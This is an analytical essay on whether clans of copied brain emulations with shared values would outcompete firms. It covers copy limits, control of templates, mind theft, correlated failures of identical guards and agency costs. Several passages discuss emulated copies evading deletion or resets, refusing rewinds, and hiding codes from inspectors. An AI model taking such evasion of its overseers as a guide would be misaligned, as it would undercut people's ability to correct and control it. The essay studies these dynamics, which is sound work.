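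The remaining arrangement gives each branch its own budget, its own field of work and a few standing rules, such as the 40-hour ceiling. It needs little communication and uses local knowledge well, but it tends to fail slowly. The head of the shipping branch sees every day how much good her branch could do with more servers, so she will sincerely ask for them, as will the head of every other branch. As the branches drift apart, their requests come to reflect different aims as well as different information. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that among both species and human organizations, winning systems often enforce loyalty and shared values on small scales, as in a team or a firm, but achieve much less of either on large scales, as in a nation. He concluded that easier value sharing would make the groups that share values somewhat larger than today's, but not worldwide.

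### Clans as institutions

In *The Age of Em*, clans borrow, bear liability, bargain over pay and act in politics as units. If a spur injures someone and ends an hour later, the victim has nobody to sue unless the clan is liable. Likewise, someone who lends to a spur can't collect after it ends unless the clan owes the debt. And if ten thousand copies of Ruth bargained for work separately, they could undercut one another until the wage only just paid for their hardware.

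Hanson's clans stay united by keeping members from competing or arguing with each other. He expects copies to bond better if they avoid meeting directly. He also expects each social setting to contain only one emulation from any clan, which avoids complicated relationships. A clan might still coach each member through a voice in the head, using statistics about what happened to similar copies who faced the same choice. This unity is much weaker than the kind Shulman describes. Hanson's emulations feel so secure in their clans that they put most of their energy into identifying with a job and a team. In occupations that employ many copies, team members also mostly socialize with each other, so a clan member might well side with her teammates over her clan if their interests conflicted.

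Hanson also expects the emulation economy to select for people who are good at governing copies of themselves. Today a domineering executive may do well as long as she has patient subordinates. If her subordinates were all copies of her, each would resent taking orders as much as she would. A good template therefore has to be a tolerable boss and employee, and judge her copies' excuses fairly. Testers could check this before mass copying by having fifty copies run a small firm for a month, with the leader chosen by lot.

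Clans also cause trouble for the organizations around them. Hanson thinks clan nepotism would be a worse problem than family nepotism is today, and that emulations would need strong policies to suppress it. A Ruth who hires lawyers for a city will know exactly how other Ruths work, so even an honest preference for her own clan is hard to tell from favoritism. An outside expert is a weaker check on someone from the same clan, so Hanson expects emulations to rely less on professional experts. Shifting coalitions of clans might dominate the politics of firms and cities, with high costs from lobbying and repeated policy changes.

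The worry has some historical support. According to Overcoming Bias' *Beware Extended Family*, people in most farming societies trusted their clans and felt little obligation to treat outsiders fairly, and industrial economies grew rich in large part by reducing the power of such families. Firms that employed emulations would bring that power back. But Hanson expects a clan's reputation, and its investments in the firms that employ it, to help clan and firm trust each other.

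### How many copies to make

Shulman expects a superorganism to avoid excess copying without a court forcing it to. Suppose Ruth's clan has spent heavily on training an improved template. Customers will hire 5,000 of the improved copies at $6 an hour, and the wage falls by $1 for each additional thousand. Hardware costs $1 per copy per hour. With 5,000 copies, the clan earns $25,000 an hour after hardware costs, the most it can, and can spend the money on more research or on the hospital. With 10,000 copies, the wage is $1, which only covers the hardware.

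The clan could stop at 5,000 copies without a central office that knows every customer. It could charge each branch an internal fee of $5 an hour for every copy the branch runs. Each branch would then add copies only while a new one could earn at least $6, and would pay the fees into the common fund. Groves and Radner studied this kind of price message.

Suppose one copy decides that a museum deserves the money more than the hospital. She has one dollar and access to a rental company's servers. After an hour she has $6, so she runs six copies for the second hour, then 36, then about 215, then about 1,240. By the sixth hour she can afford as many copies as she wants. If the rest of the clan stays at 5,000, she profits most by running 2,500. That lowers the wage to $3.50, so she clears $6,250 an hour and the clan's surplus falls by half, to $12,500.

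She need not be greedy, and she has changed her mind about only one thing. If more branches follow her, and each makes the number of copies that earns it the most given what the others do, most of the surplus disappears.

| Independent branches | Copies in total | Wage per hour | Surplus per hour, all branches together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | $6.00 | $25,000 |
| 2 | 6,667 | $4.33 | $22,222 |
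| 5 | 8,333 | $2.67 | $13,889 |
| 10 | 9,091 | $1.91 | $8,264 |
| 100 | 9,901 | $1.10 | $980 |

Restraint therefore depends on the least reliable member. If each of 5,000 copies has a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning out like the museum's supporter, the chance that at least one does is about 39 percent. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, a set of notes on a world of biological clones, suggests that over generations a clan would build its knowledge of itself into its schools, cooking and customs, so anyone who left would lose the benefit. This would deter emulations less, because a defector's improved skills are in her own head and she copies them along with herself.

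The more obvious remedy is law. Before the scan, Ruth could sign a contract forbidding any copy of her to make further copies without the clan's permission, and every copy would remember signing it. Hanson points out on Overcoming Bias that emulations will need property rights in any case, to stop copies of other people from robbing or enslaving them. Once courts and police exist for that purpose, he argues, applying the same rules among copies of one person should take little effort compared with maintaining strong shared values. He seems to be right about a single defector, since a court order to the rental company would stop her even if the devotion of the other 4,999 copies did not. Shulman's point still holds where courts have no power, for example between hostile countries, or where enforcement would mean searching every server for unlicensed Ruths. A clan could use both methods, and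 the more loyal its members were, the less often it would need the courts.

How much a clan gains by limiting its copies depends on the competition. If another clan's lawyers do four fifths as much work per hour and will work for $1, customers will pay at most $1.25 for a Ruth. The clan's profit then peaks at about $2,400 an hour with 9,750 copies, only slightly fewer than the 10,000 that unrestrained copying would produce. Hanson expects near-subsistence wages once about a thousand people have been scanned for such work, which would leave few clans far enough ahead of their rivals to gain much by limiting their copies.

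### Who controls the template

Whoever chooses which snapshot to copy, when to start it and what to tell it can shape the clan more than any vote among its members. A reader of Hanson's post on superorganisms argued that shared values would not be enough, since copies who all believed that the individual comes first would share a value but make a poor superorganism. The reader thought each member must put the group's needs, as set out by a particular command hierarchy, above her own life, and that members could then differ about everything else. This settles who decides within the clan, but it also gives whoever heads the hierarchy a workforce that will not resist. *Incentives in Teams* treats a similar case, an organization whose objective is its head's preferences.

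How control of the clan can change hands depends on whom or what the copies are loyal to. If they are loyal to Ruth, who is still alive, they will have to choose between her wishes at the time of the scan and her wishes at seventy, and when she dies they may split over who speaks for her. If they are loyal to a firm, anyone who buys the firm acquires them too, and Hanson expects the emulation economy to give hostile takeovers more support. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?* raises the question of what would stop a military clan from launching a coup, and a government that staffs its army with copies of one saved mind faces the same question. In human armies some units usually stay loyal, or at least hesitate, but soldiers copied from one template and given the same news might all obey or all revolt.

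Loyalty to a cause avoids these problems, because nobody can buy or inherit it. But a clan may serve a mistaken cause for a very long time. Resets keep copies from drifting away from good values, but they also soon replace any copy who comes to see the mistake with one who has not. Shulman thought such copies, with perhaps one for every other resident of a country, could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent totalitarian state.

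Human clans give some evidence about who benefits from a group's loyalty. *The Costs and Benefits of Clan Culture* compares Chinese counties with strong and weak clan ties. When the government made farmers surrender their livestock for little compensation in 1955–56, strong-clan areas lost much less of it, but more people died in those areas during the famine of 1959–61. The paper explains the contrast partly by elites' use of kinship as a means of control. Clan members are not copies, and strong-clan areas may have differed in other ways, but the explanation suggests that the ties that help copies resist outsiders could also leave them exposed to their own leaders.

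A clan could divide control of its template, for example by requiring Ruth, the hospital's trustees and a panel of working copies chosen by lot to agree before anyone starts or changes it. Hanson notes that emulations who can veto new copies feel a stronger ownership of their existence. Giving the template herself a veto would add another safeguard, since each new copy could read her instructions before agreeing to work. Shulman's joint inspection teams, with members from several clans, apply a similar idea between governments. Each added veto makes the clan harder to seize but also harder to correct. If the trustees wanted to replace an outdated template and the working copies, all made from her, preferred to keep her, the clan would go on using her.

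## Protecting a clan whose members share memories and weaknesses

Dividing control of the template protects a clan from its own leaders, but it does not stop a thief who has a copy of Ruth, the contract lawyer, from running her on his own hardware. Hanson thinks most emulations would fear mind theft because it could lead to torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments. The stolen copy would suffer any torture or slavery, but the exposed secrets and lost investments would hurt the other Ruths even if the thief treated that copy well.

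A thief who steals one Ruth gets her memories, most of which the other Ruths share, and a working example of how they all think. The clan can change any password he learns, but it can't easily change how its members respond to flattery.

### Secrets from before the copying

Suppose a copy starts from Tuesday's nine o'clock snapshot and works until a thief duplicates her on Thursday. The thief gains access to everything Ruth knew on Tuesday morning, including her clients' confidences, the clan's passwords and the lowest fee it would accept. The thief can also learn what that copy has done since then, but not what the other Ruths have done.

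A thief targeting an ordinary firm with 5,000 employees would have to find the few who know something valuable, but if a clan starts 5,000 copies from one well-briefed snapshot, stealing any one of them is enough. If thieves have a 1 in 100,000 chance of stealing any particular copy in a year, the chance that they get at least one of the 5,000 is about 5 percent. With a million copies, it is above 99.99 percent. Archives add to the danger because a stored file holds as much information as a running copy.

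If someone stole a copy of a member of Ruth's clan, the clan might never find out, because duplicating a file leaves the original in place. Members could not expose the impostor by asking about Ruth's childhood, since the stolen copy would answer as well as any of them. Hanson expects that emulations can usually verify whom they are dealing with and that they will want reliable records of their copy history. Members of Ruth's clan would have to prove their identity with something that each copy acquired after branching.

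### One copy as a guide to the others

New passwords would not protect the clan from a thief who studies how the stolen copy thinks. He could rehearse a negotiation with her to learn which offer the other Ruths would probably accept and which arguments would sway them. In a 2016 Econlib post, Bryan Caplan expected owners of emulations to test a few dozen copies and apply the results to the rest. The staged tests a clan uses to check its template's loyalty would also show a thief how to deal with everyone made from that template.

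The clan that hires out 5,000 improved copies at $6 an hour each earns a surplus of $25,000 an hour. If its customers learned from a stolen copy that the clan would accept $2 rather than lose their business, they could hold out for that price, and the surplus would fall to $5,000. The clan could protect itself by announcing a fixed price and refusing to bargain, but it would then lose customers who were worth keeping at a discount.

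This kind of knowledge can stay useful for years, since adults' values usually change slowly. A clan that resets its workers to the same snapshot every morning is even more vulnerable, because the stolen copy remains an accurate guide for as long as the clan uses that snapshot. Shared devotion also means an enemy could pressure every member with the same threat, such as a threat to the children's hospital that every Ruth cares about.

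Being easy to predict can also be an advantage. Hanson expects the thousand most productive clans to know one another very well and to discriminate against less common ones. He also thinks some emulations would let anyone copy and run them. A client who had tested Ruth's honesty would hire her sooner. Predictability hurts the clan mainly when the other side gains from its loss, as in a price negotiation or a fraud.

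### Whether theft would pay

Shulman expects strong incentives for piracy because emulation labor would make up a much larger share of business costs than any software does today. Hanson points out that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves. He expects almost all wages to fall to no more than about four times the cost of the hardware. If hardware costs $1 an hour, a thief who put a stolen copy to work would gain at most about $3 an hour, and often much less.

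Both can be right, because the profit depends on whom the thief steals. He would gain little from an ordinary lawyer whose wage barely covers the cost of her hardware. He would gain much more from an improved Ruth who earns $6, since he would have spent nothing on her training. If he hired her out in competition with the clan, he could harm it as much as a defector could. Thieves therefore have the most to gain from the clans that Shulman expects to do best, those that pay for research and then limit their numbers.

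The stolen copy might refuse to work if she knew she had been stolen. But a spur is used to starting in a virtual office and reading her instructions, so if the thief gave her an ordinary lease, she would have no reason to suspect the theft.

Hanson expects staged realities to keep emulations loyal, and they can also help against a thief. A stolen Ruth who was asked for a client's secrets might think it was a loyalty test and refuse. This suspicion would protect the clan's secrets better than its labor, because a stolen copy who was leased out would see nothing that looked like a test. The suspicion would also slow the clan in a real emergency, when a copy has to act on strange orders at once.

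How often thieves succeed depends on computer security in general. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that emulation would be comparatively safe if people could enforce their property rights in processor time. If processor time is easy to steal, they expect emulation to destabilize relations between countries. These rights also matter to a clan, because a thief needs somewhere to run stolen emulations. If he has to rent servers, he leaves records and pays the market price.

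Their advice on openness also depends on whether the computers that run emulations can be kept secure. If so, they think publishing the technology would make it safer, but if insecurity is deep and unavoidable, openness may be more dangerous. They see some reasons to expect the more secure outcome and tentatively favor open methods. Hanson is also fairly hopeful. He writes that many strategies are available against mind theft, though he says his main forecast could go wrong if, among other things, computer security proves harder to achieve.

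### Ten guards and one deception

A clan that expects attacks will want more than one guard. Suppose ten copies protect the hospital's money, and each has a 5 percent chance of falling for a given forged order. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten fall for it is 0.05^10, or about 1 in 10 trillion. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. If the ten are identical and see the same forgery in the same circumstances, either all of them fall for it or none do, so both chances are 5 percent.

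Real copies would probably be somewhere in between. The middle rows of the table assume that some forgeries fool all ten guards at once by exploiting a shared weakness, and that the guards' other mistakes are unrelated.

| How the guards' mistakes are related | Chance that all ten fail | Chance that at least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1 in 10 trillion | 40% |
| A tenth of each guard's mistakes come from a shared weakness | 1 in 200 | 37% |
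| Half of them do | 1 in 40 | 25% |
| Identical guards, same forgery | 1 in 20 | 5% |

The average number of guards who fail is 0.5 in every row. Likeness only changes whether they fail together. If all ten guards must approve before the money moves, the middle column matters, and identical guards are a very bad choice. If each guard alone can release the money, the last column matters, and identical guards are the best choice because the forger gets only one chance against ten identical Ruths, instead of ten separate chances against ten different people.

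The second row matters most for planning. A small shared weakness removes nearly all the protection that ten guards seemed to offer, but hardly changes the chance that a given guard lapses. A clan could estimate the size of this weakness by testing each of several hundred forgeries on ten copies at different times of day. If every forgery fooled either all the copies or none, their mistakes would be almost entirely shared.

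These figures are for one attempt. Against identical guards, a forger with 14 unrelated forgeries has a 51 percent chance that at least one will fool them all. If he has also stolen a copy of a guard, he can test forgeries on her in private. After 100 unrelated forgeries, he would have a 99 percent chance of knowing one that fools her, and it would probably fool every identical guard in the same state of mind. The clan would see only one attempt. If the ten guards were different people, he would learn much less about the other nine from a copy of one. He could still rob a clan that let any one guard release the money, but not a clan that required all ten to agree.

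A clan can't confirm a figure such as 1 in 10 trillion by testing. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered the corresponding problem for aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They conclude that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent when the required failure rates are extremely low, and that the informal arguments for independence are too weak to replace an experiment. To be 95 percent confident that all ten guards fail together less than once in 10 trillion attempts, the clan would need about 30 trillion trials without a joint failure. If each trial took ten guards an hour, a million copies would need about 34,000 subjective years.

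### Programs that fail together

Engineers have tried to make failures independent. In *N-version programming*, several people write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method works well only if the programmers make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson tested this in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities, told not to discuss the work, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Each first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not filter out common faults. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a program they had checked thoroughly.

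The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 gave the right results more than 99.9 percent of the time. But some cases made eight programs fail at once. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post on software research, reports that two or more programs failed together in 1,255 of the million cases, compared with about 127 expected if the failures had been independent. In a questionnaire, the students named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest, which suggests a reason.

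Supporters of the method objected, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misstating what the experiment had done. According to Shape of Code, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the test in 2026 with 69 programs written in three programming languages by AI coding agents from five vendors. Individually, these programs failed less often than the students' had. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been 6 for the Pascal programs, 57 for Python and 6 for Rust, but the actual numbers were 426, 424 and 424.

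Part of the overlap in the students' mistakes may come from the shared specification. Shape of Code notes that people often raise this possibility but reports no known published study that tests it. For a clan, this would mean that guards from ten families could still fail together if one person briefed them all and got something wrong. Copies of Ruth have far more in common than a briefing, so their mistakes should overlap more than the students' did.

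Some safety systems use two programs to check each other instead of taking a vote. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red whenever two programs disagreed. Such a system catches mistakes that make the programs disagree, but misses a mistake that leads both to the same wrong answer. A firm that has a second Ruth check the first one's work on a lease takes the same risk. If both started from one snapshot, their agreement is weak evidence that either read a clause correctly.

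The argument against running many copies of one system became prominent in 2003, when Dan Geer and six other security specialists published *CyberInsecurity*. They argued that because most of the world's computers ran Microsoft's software, one flaw could expose nearly all of them to the same attack. The usual reply is that an organization running several systems has to maintain and defend each of them, and may do it badly. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, while computers on other operating systems kept working. The crashed machines were less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, but airlines canceled flights and hospitals postponed operations.

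The company had sent the same mistake to all of those machines at about the same time; nobody had attacked them. A clan could harm itself in the same way by replacing all its workers at once with copies of a flawed new template. It could limit the damage by starting a few hundred copies first and watching for problems before replacing the rest. Meanwhile, it would have two kinds of member, who might disagree.

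### What each defense costs the clan's unity

Mixing templates is the most direct way to deal with shared weaknesses. Suppose Ruth's clan hires Omar, an auditor from another clan, and requires both a Ruth and an Omar to approve each payment. If each has a 5 percent chance of falling for a forgery and their mistakes are unrelated, both fall for it 0.25 percent of the time. If they fail together ten times as often, roughly the excess in the student experiment, both fall for it 2.5 percent of the time, still half the 5 percent risk of using two identical Ruths.

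The drawback is that Omar doesn't care about the hospital, so the clan has to pay him, watch him and enforce a contract. Shared values were supposed to avoid these expenses. A Ruth who separated from the others ten years ago might be a compromise. She would probably still want the hospital built, although the years that made her a useful check would also have given her values time to drift. She would also share more of the others' blind spots than Omar does.

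A clan can protect its secrets by dividing them among its members. For example, it can split the key to its funds into ten pieces so that any six holders can rebuild it and any five learn nothing from theirs. A thief who takes one copy then gets one useless piece, provided that the copies received their pieces after they branched. But this defense does little against a shared weakness. Suppose a trick has a 5 percent chance of getting any given holder to give up a piece. If the holders' mistakes were unrelated, the chance that six or more would give up their pieces would be about 1 in 360,000. If the holders were identical, all ten would give them up 5 percent of the time. Dividing secrets also means that members know different things, and the clan loses income whenever they decide without consulting one another.

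A clan could keep its snapshots ignorant and tell each copy only what she needs to know after she starts, so a thief would find little in the archives. But each spur would then have to spend part of her short life reading, whereas a clan that briefs one Ruth before copying her has to do the briefing only once.

Short lives limit how much a copy learns and how long a thief has to reach her while she runs. They don't reduce the clan's unity, since frequent resets keep the Ruths alike, but the resets also preserve every shared weakness. A guard who restarts from Tuesday's snapshot each morning doesn't remember the forgery she detected the day before, so the forger can improve it and try again. The clan could give each new guard a list of past attempts, though she would need time to read it.

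Copies can change their secrets after branching, so that a copy stolen earlier knows only the old ones. Each new Ruth could choose her own secret key when she starts and register a matching public key, which others can use to check her messages but not to imitate her. A copy stolen before that moment would have no registered key, and the other Ruths could refuse to deal with her. Hanson expects emulations to make wider use of this kind of cryptography. This does not protect information that nobody can change, such as a client's old confession. Ruths also can no longer trust one another just because they are Ruths. Whoever keeps the register decides who counts as a member, and so has some of the power that comes with controlling the template.

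Outsiders can check the clan without joining it. Shulman describes a version of this for treaties between governments, each run by copies from its own superorganism. Joint teams with members from every lineage would inspect each country, and the teams would run inside open-source software that protects them from tampering. Any member could raise the alarm alone. The team's messages would be short and public to prevent members from hiding codes in them. Regular resets to a saved state would keep the inspectors from taking home what they had learned.

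Because one alarm is enough, a violation goes unreported only if every inspector misses it or keeps quiet. This makes a team of different inspectors much better at catching violations than a team of identical ones, but it also makes false alarms more common. If each of ten inspectors wrongly reports a violation in 1 percent of inspections, and their mistakes are unrelated, about 10 percent of inspections would produce a false alarm, compared with 1 percent for ten copies who saw the same evidence. A clan that opened its records to such a team would have to accept those interruptions and trust that the resets really happened.

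A technical defense would protect the copy herself. Christiano (2021), in *Secure homes for digital people*, proposes scrambling an emulation together with a small virtual home, so that others could run the program but not read or alter it. A thief could still save her state and restart her from it repeatedly, trying something different each time. To prevent this, a tamper-resistant device would number and sign everything that reaches her, and she would respond only to the next item in the sequence. Making a second copy of her would require her permission.

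If Ruth could refuse a rewind, she could stop a thief, but she could also refuse a reset by her own clan. The clan would then depend on her consent each time instead of on its control of the hardware. This should be no problem for a superorganism in Shulman's sense, since its members agree to resets anyway. If a clan's members began to change their minds, it would find out quickly because they could refuse.

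Cost is the larger obstacle. Christiano estimates that current methods slow computation by a factor of around ten billion. He thinks later methods might reduce that to a factor of two, but considers ten or ten thousand also plausible, and expects that most digital people will never have this protection. Even a factor of two would double the hardware bill for a lease-reading spur whose wage barely covers the original bill. The clan might pay that much for the few Ruths who hold the keys to the hospital's money.

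## How far a clan would outcompete other organizations

A clan that pays for guards, auditors and protected servers still has to get more out of its hardware than its rivals do. Those rivals could be firms of biological humans, firms of self-interested emulations working under contract, or other devoted clans. How much the clan gains from its members' devotion depends on which of these it is competing against.

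### Firms of biological humans

Suppose a human contract lawyer costs $100 an hour and the hardware to run an emulation costs $1 an hour. A firm that pays self-interested emulations $4 an hour, about the most Hanson expects, can review leases for a twenty-fifth of what the human firm spends. If devotion made Ruth's clan 20 percent more productive, it could do an hour's worth of the same work for $3.33. A client who leaves the human firm for either the emulation firm or the clan saves at least $96 an hour.

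Speed also helps every emulation equally. At a thousand times human speed, an emulated lawyer can do a year of trial preparation in under nine hours. Hanson expects the economy to double every few weeks, partly because factories could make workers as fast as they make other machines, while human workers take about twenty years to grow up.

Copying would also let an organization reproduce its best management, which human firms do badly. In *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?*, Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2019) surveyed about 35,000 American factories in 2010 and again in 2015, asking how each one monitored production, set targets and rewarded its staff. About 40 percent of the variation in management practices was between factories of the same firm. Practices varied more within larger firms, largely because those firms operated in more places and industries.

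*What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay about companies staffed by copies of artificial minds rather than emulations, quotes the writer Gwern Branwen on why excellent companies do not clone themselves and take over every market. He answers that companies consist of people, who cannot be copied. A firm of emulations could copy the manager of its best office and her whole staff, but those copies would not have to share a goal or accept deletion. Emulations could therefore drive every human firm out of business without confirming Shulman's claim, which only competition between clans and self-interested emulations would test.

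### What agency costs amount to

Much of the advantage Ruth's clan has over self-interested emulations should come from lower agency costs. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines these as the sum of three costs: the employer's spending on monitoring, the worker's spending on *bonding* (guarantees of her own good conduct), and the *residual loss* that remains because her decisions still differ from the ones the employer would want. Suppose a firm pays a self-interested lawyer for $100 worth of work. If the firm spends $5 checking her time sheets, she spends $2 keeping records that prove her honesty, and she still pads her hours by $8, the agency cost is $15. Jensen and Meckling argue that such costs arise wherever people cooperate and generally can't be removed for free.

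Monitoring is the easiest of these to count. The economists Samuel Bowles and Arjun Jayadev use the term *guard labor* for work that protects property and keeps other people in line. According to Quartz's *Is US inequality shown by the number of people who earn their living guarding other people's stuff?*, in 2011 5.2 million Americans worked as guards, served in the armed forces or made weapons, about 3 percent of the labor force. Petach and Wilson (2024), in *The Rise of Guard Labor in the United States*, count all occupations devoted to extracting work from others, including supervisors. By that measure, the share rose from 19.5 percent in 1950 to 29.4 percent in 2017.

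A devoted clan would still need some of those supervisors. Econlib (2007) contrasted Bowles and Jayadev's view of supervisors with that of economist Douglass North, who thought they add value by making property rights work. North estimated that half of American output consists of processing transactions. Even copies with one goal would need someone to find out how many drafters are free each morning, so loyalty would eliminate only part of a supervisor's job.

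Employers can also deter shirking by paying more than the market rate, so that workers have more to lose if they are fired. In a simplified version of Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz's 1984 theory, if slacking for a while is worth $1 to a worker and her employer catches one slacker in ten, the job must be worth at least $10 more to her than the alternative. Alan Krueger (1991) looked for such extra pay by comparing American fast-food restaurants run by the chains with those owned by franchisees, who keep the profit and so have more reason to watch the staff. The chain-run restaurants paid assistant and shift managers about 9 percent more, and full-time crew about 2 percent more.

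An emulation who lives on her wages may lose her hardware along with her job, so the threat of firing should motivate her without much extra pay. The threat does not work on a selfish spur, a short-lived copy, because she has little to fear from being fired when she will end soon anyway. She also cannot spend a bonus. Her employer has to check her work, choose someone who cares about the copies that come after her, or accept the slacking.

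Edward Lazear measured a residual loss at Safelite, an American company that replaces windshields, when it switched from hourly pay to pay per windshield in the 1990s. The new incentive raised the average worker's output by about 22 percent, which implies that workers on hourly pay had been producing about 82 percent of what they could. Safelite recovered the loss without changing anyone's values, which is harder to do where output is difficult to count, as with a lawyer's advice.

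These figures allow a rough estimate. If *m* is the share of the workforce whose only function is to keep others working, *s* the share of output lost to slacking, and *p* the extra pay, then a firm of self-interested workers spends (1 + *p*) / ((1 − *m*)(1 − *s*)) times as much per unit of output as an organization without these costs. Supervisors and similar workers make up about 26 percent of the labor force in the broad count. The table shows results if a tenth, a quarter or half of their work is policing, and its highest values for pay and slacking come from the restaurants and Safelite.

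| Estimate | Policing (*m*) | Slacking (*s*) | Extra pay (*p*) | Advantage of a fully devoted organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3% | 2% | 0% | 5% |
| Middle | 7% | 8% | 2% | 19% |
| High | 13% | 18% | 9% | 53% |

The high estimate probably counts some costs twice, because employers who supervise closely don't need to offer as much extra pay. Petach and Wilson found that more supervision goes with lower wages for everybody else.

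Differences between firms give a second estimate. *Why do management practices differ across firms and countries?* (Bloom and Van Reenen) reports that factories at the 90th percentile of an American industry make four times as much per employee as those at the 10th, and that inputs such as machinery explain only half of that gap. *Management as a Technology?* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen 2016) puts the remaining difference in efficiency at almost twofold and attributes about 30 percent of it to management. The survey of American factories attributed 22 percent. If those fractions apply to a twofold gap on a logarithmic scale, management makes the best-managed firms 2^0.22 to 2^0.30 times as efficient as the worst, a gain of 16 to 23 percent. The surveys measure monitoring and incentives, which exist largely to control agency costs, but they also measure target-setting, which a devoted clan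 would still need.

Both methods suggest an advantage of around 20 percent. A clan that had to choose its template from the 1 person in 1,000 committed enough for the role would need an advantage of about 25 percent to make up for the lost talent. On these numbers it would fall slightly behind a firm of abler, selfish emulations, unless the selfish ones refused to work as short-lived copies (spurs) and so gave up a two- or threefold gain. Shulman's case therefore depends much more on whether self-interested copies will accept short lives under contract than on how much they overstate their hours.

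Devotion can even raise agency costs for the clan's customers. If a shipping company hires ten Ruths as lawyers, they are loyal to their children's hospital, not to the company. A selfish lawyer might report an overcharging colleague for a reward, but a Ruth has little reason to report another Ruth, since both want the hospital to have the money. *What fully automated firms will look like* describes a similar split, in which the copies' aims don't conflict with each other but conflict more sharply with those of outside shareholders, who know much less than the copies do. A clan avoids this problem only if it owns the business and sells finished products that customers can judge for themselves.

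### Kibbutzim and family firms

Israel's kibbutzim, communities that traditionally shared their income equally, are a long-running test of cooperation without individual pay. Members chose to live there, many for ideological reasons, and their neighbors could see who was not working. In *The Limits of Equality*, Ran Abramitzky (2008) found that the system seemed to have more trouble keeping members than motivating them. The most productive members were the most likely to leave, because they could earn much more elsewhere. Kibbutzim kept members partly by owning property in common, so that anyone who left lost their share. When many kibbutzim fell into financial trouble in the 1980s, that share shrank, and the poorer ones moved further toward paying people according to their work.

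A clan has the advantage that its members all start with the same ability, so no gifted minority subsidizes the rest. But whenever the clan limits its numbers to keep wages up, its members could earn more by leaving, and a copy who leaves, unlike a farmer, can make more copies of itself.

In a 2006 experiment by Bradley Ruffle and Richard Sosis, kibbutz members cooperated more with anonymous members of their own kibbutz than with city residents. They cooperated with city residents no more than other city residents did. People who share a goal may cooperate very well with one another but no better than usual with outsiders, which fits Hanson's worry about clan nepotism.

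Agency costs should be low in family firms, because a daughter who will inherit the business has good reason to look after it, but the family has few people to choose from. Morten Bennedsen and colleagues (2007), in *Inside the Family Firm*, studied Danish companies that replaced their chief executives. Families often keep control when a firm is doing unusually well or badly, which would distort a simple comparison, so the researchers used the sex of the departing executive's first child, which affects whether a relative takes over but should have no other effect on profits. Appointing a relative cut the firm's operating return on assets by at least 4 percentage points, so firms lost more from the narrow choice of leader than they gained from loyalty. Similarly, a clan that chooses its template for commitment may lose more in ability than it gains in trust.

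### Hanson's case for contracts

Shulman's paper makes the general claim that coordination brings huge gains, that shared values help groups coordinate, and that sharing values is easy. In a reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubts the last point because shared values weaken as groups grow, both in nature and in human organizations. If sharing values across large groups were easy and valuable, he would expect evolution and competition to have produced more of it by now.

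The other claim is that emulations in particular can gain a great deal from deletion and shared loyalty. Hanson answers that property rights, contracts and trade would capture most of those gains cheaply. He points out that farmers have long starved when they could not grow enough on their own land, and lost out to others who used land better. This did not require farmers to be devoted to agriculture.

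Emulations can agree in advance, by contract, to be deleted. Suppose a selfish Ruth signs a contract at nine o'clock that gives each of her copies one hour of server time, after which the hosting company will end the copy. If a copy changes its mind at 9:59, the company still stops renting it hardware when the hour is up. The same clause can cover the training experiments, which end 999 copies out of 1,000, and the resets that keep workers alike. The copies do not have to be willing at the end, as long as they cannot get more hardware.

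Readers of Overcoming Bias pressed Hanson on that condition. He had said that a clan pays for its members' training and marketing and takes part of their wages in return, so a copy may accept a job only if the pay covers the clan's share. One critic objected that a copy facing death would break this contract and work for less, and that a single such copy could destroy the clan's profit by undercutting the others. The critic added that the clan could not deter the copy with threats, since it was about to end the copy anyway. Hanson replied that clans that fail to enforce their contracts cannot recover their fixed costs and go bankrupt.

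His answer explains why surviving clans would have such contracts, but not how they would enforce them. Enforcement would come mostly from the host's control of the hardware, which does not depend on fear. The clan also needs the courts to stop anyone else from running its copies. The critic pictured an underground railroad of sympathizers moving a copy that is trying to get out. The contract will usually hold if courts can punish whoever rents servers to an escaped Ruth, but not if servers are plentiful and anonymous.

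Another reader gave an example in which a clan that relies on contracts seems to miss a large gain. Suppose the cheapest way for a clan to learn a new technology is to teach one member, turn off all the others and copy her. If control is spread evenly and members want to live, they will vote against the plan. Hanson disagreed that clans would be stuck, arguing that member control should work best among people so alike. But their similarity does not help when each wants to be the one who survives.

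A clan can solve most of the problem with money. If it has 10,000 members, the training takes 100 hours and hardware costs $1 an hour, teaching everybody costs $1 million and teaching one member costs $100. The clan can offer each of the others about $100 to stand aside. That buys 100 hours at full speed, or about eleven years of retirement at a thousandth of that speed, which is longer than Hanson expects the whole era to last. If some copies refused that price, the superorganism would still have a real advantage, and its size would depend on how many refused.

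### Whether shared values make organizations larger

*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* draws the opposite conclusion from the same pattern of loyalty and size. Its argument is about artificial general intelligence but also applies to emulations. Companies stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number and eventually outweighs the savings from size. Copies that all serve one person would avoid the costs of differing aims, such as office politics, auditing and deals lost to mistrust. According to the essay, there is no apparent reason why copies of one mind could not run the whole economy.

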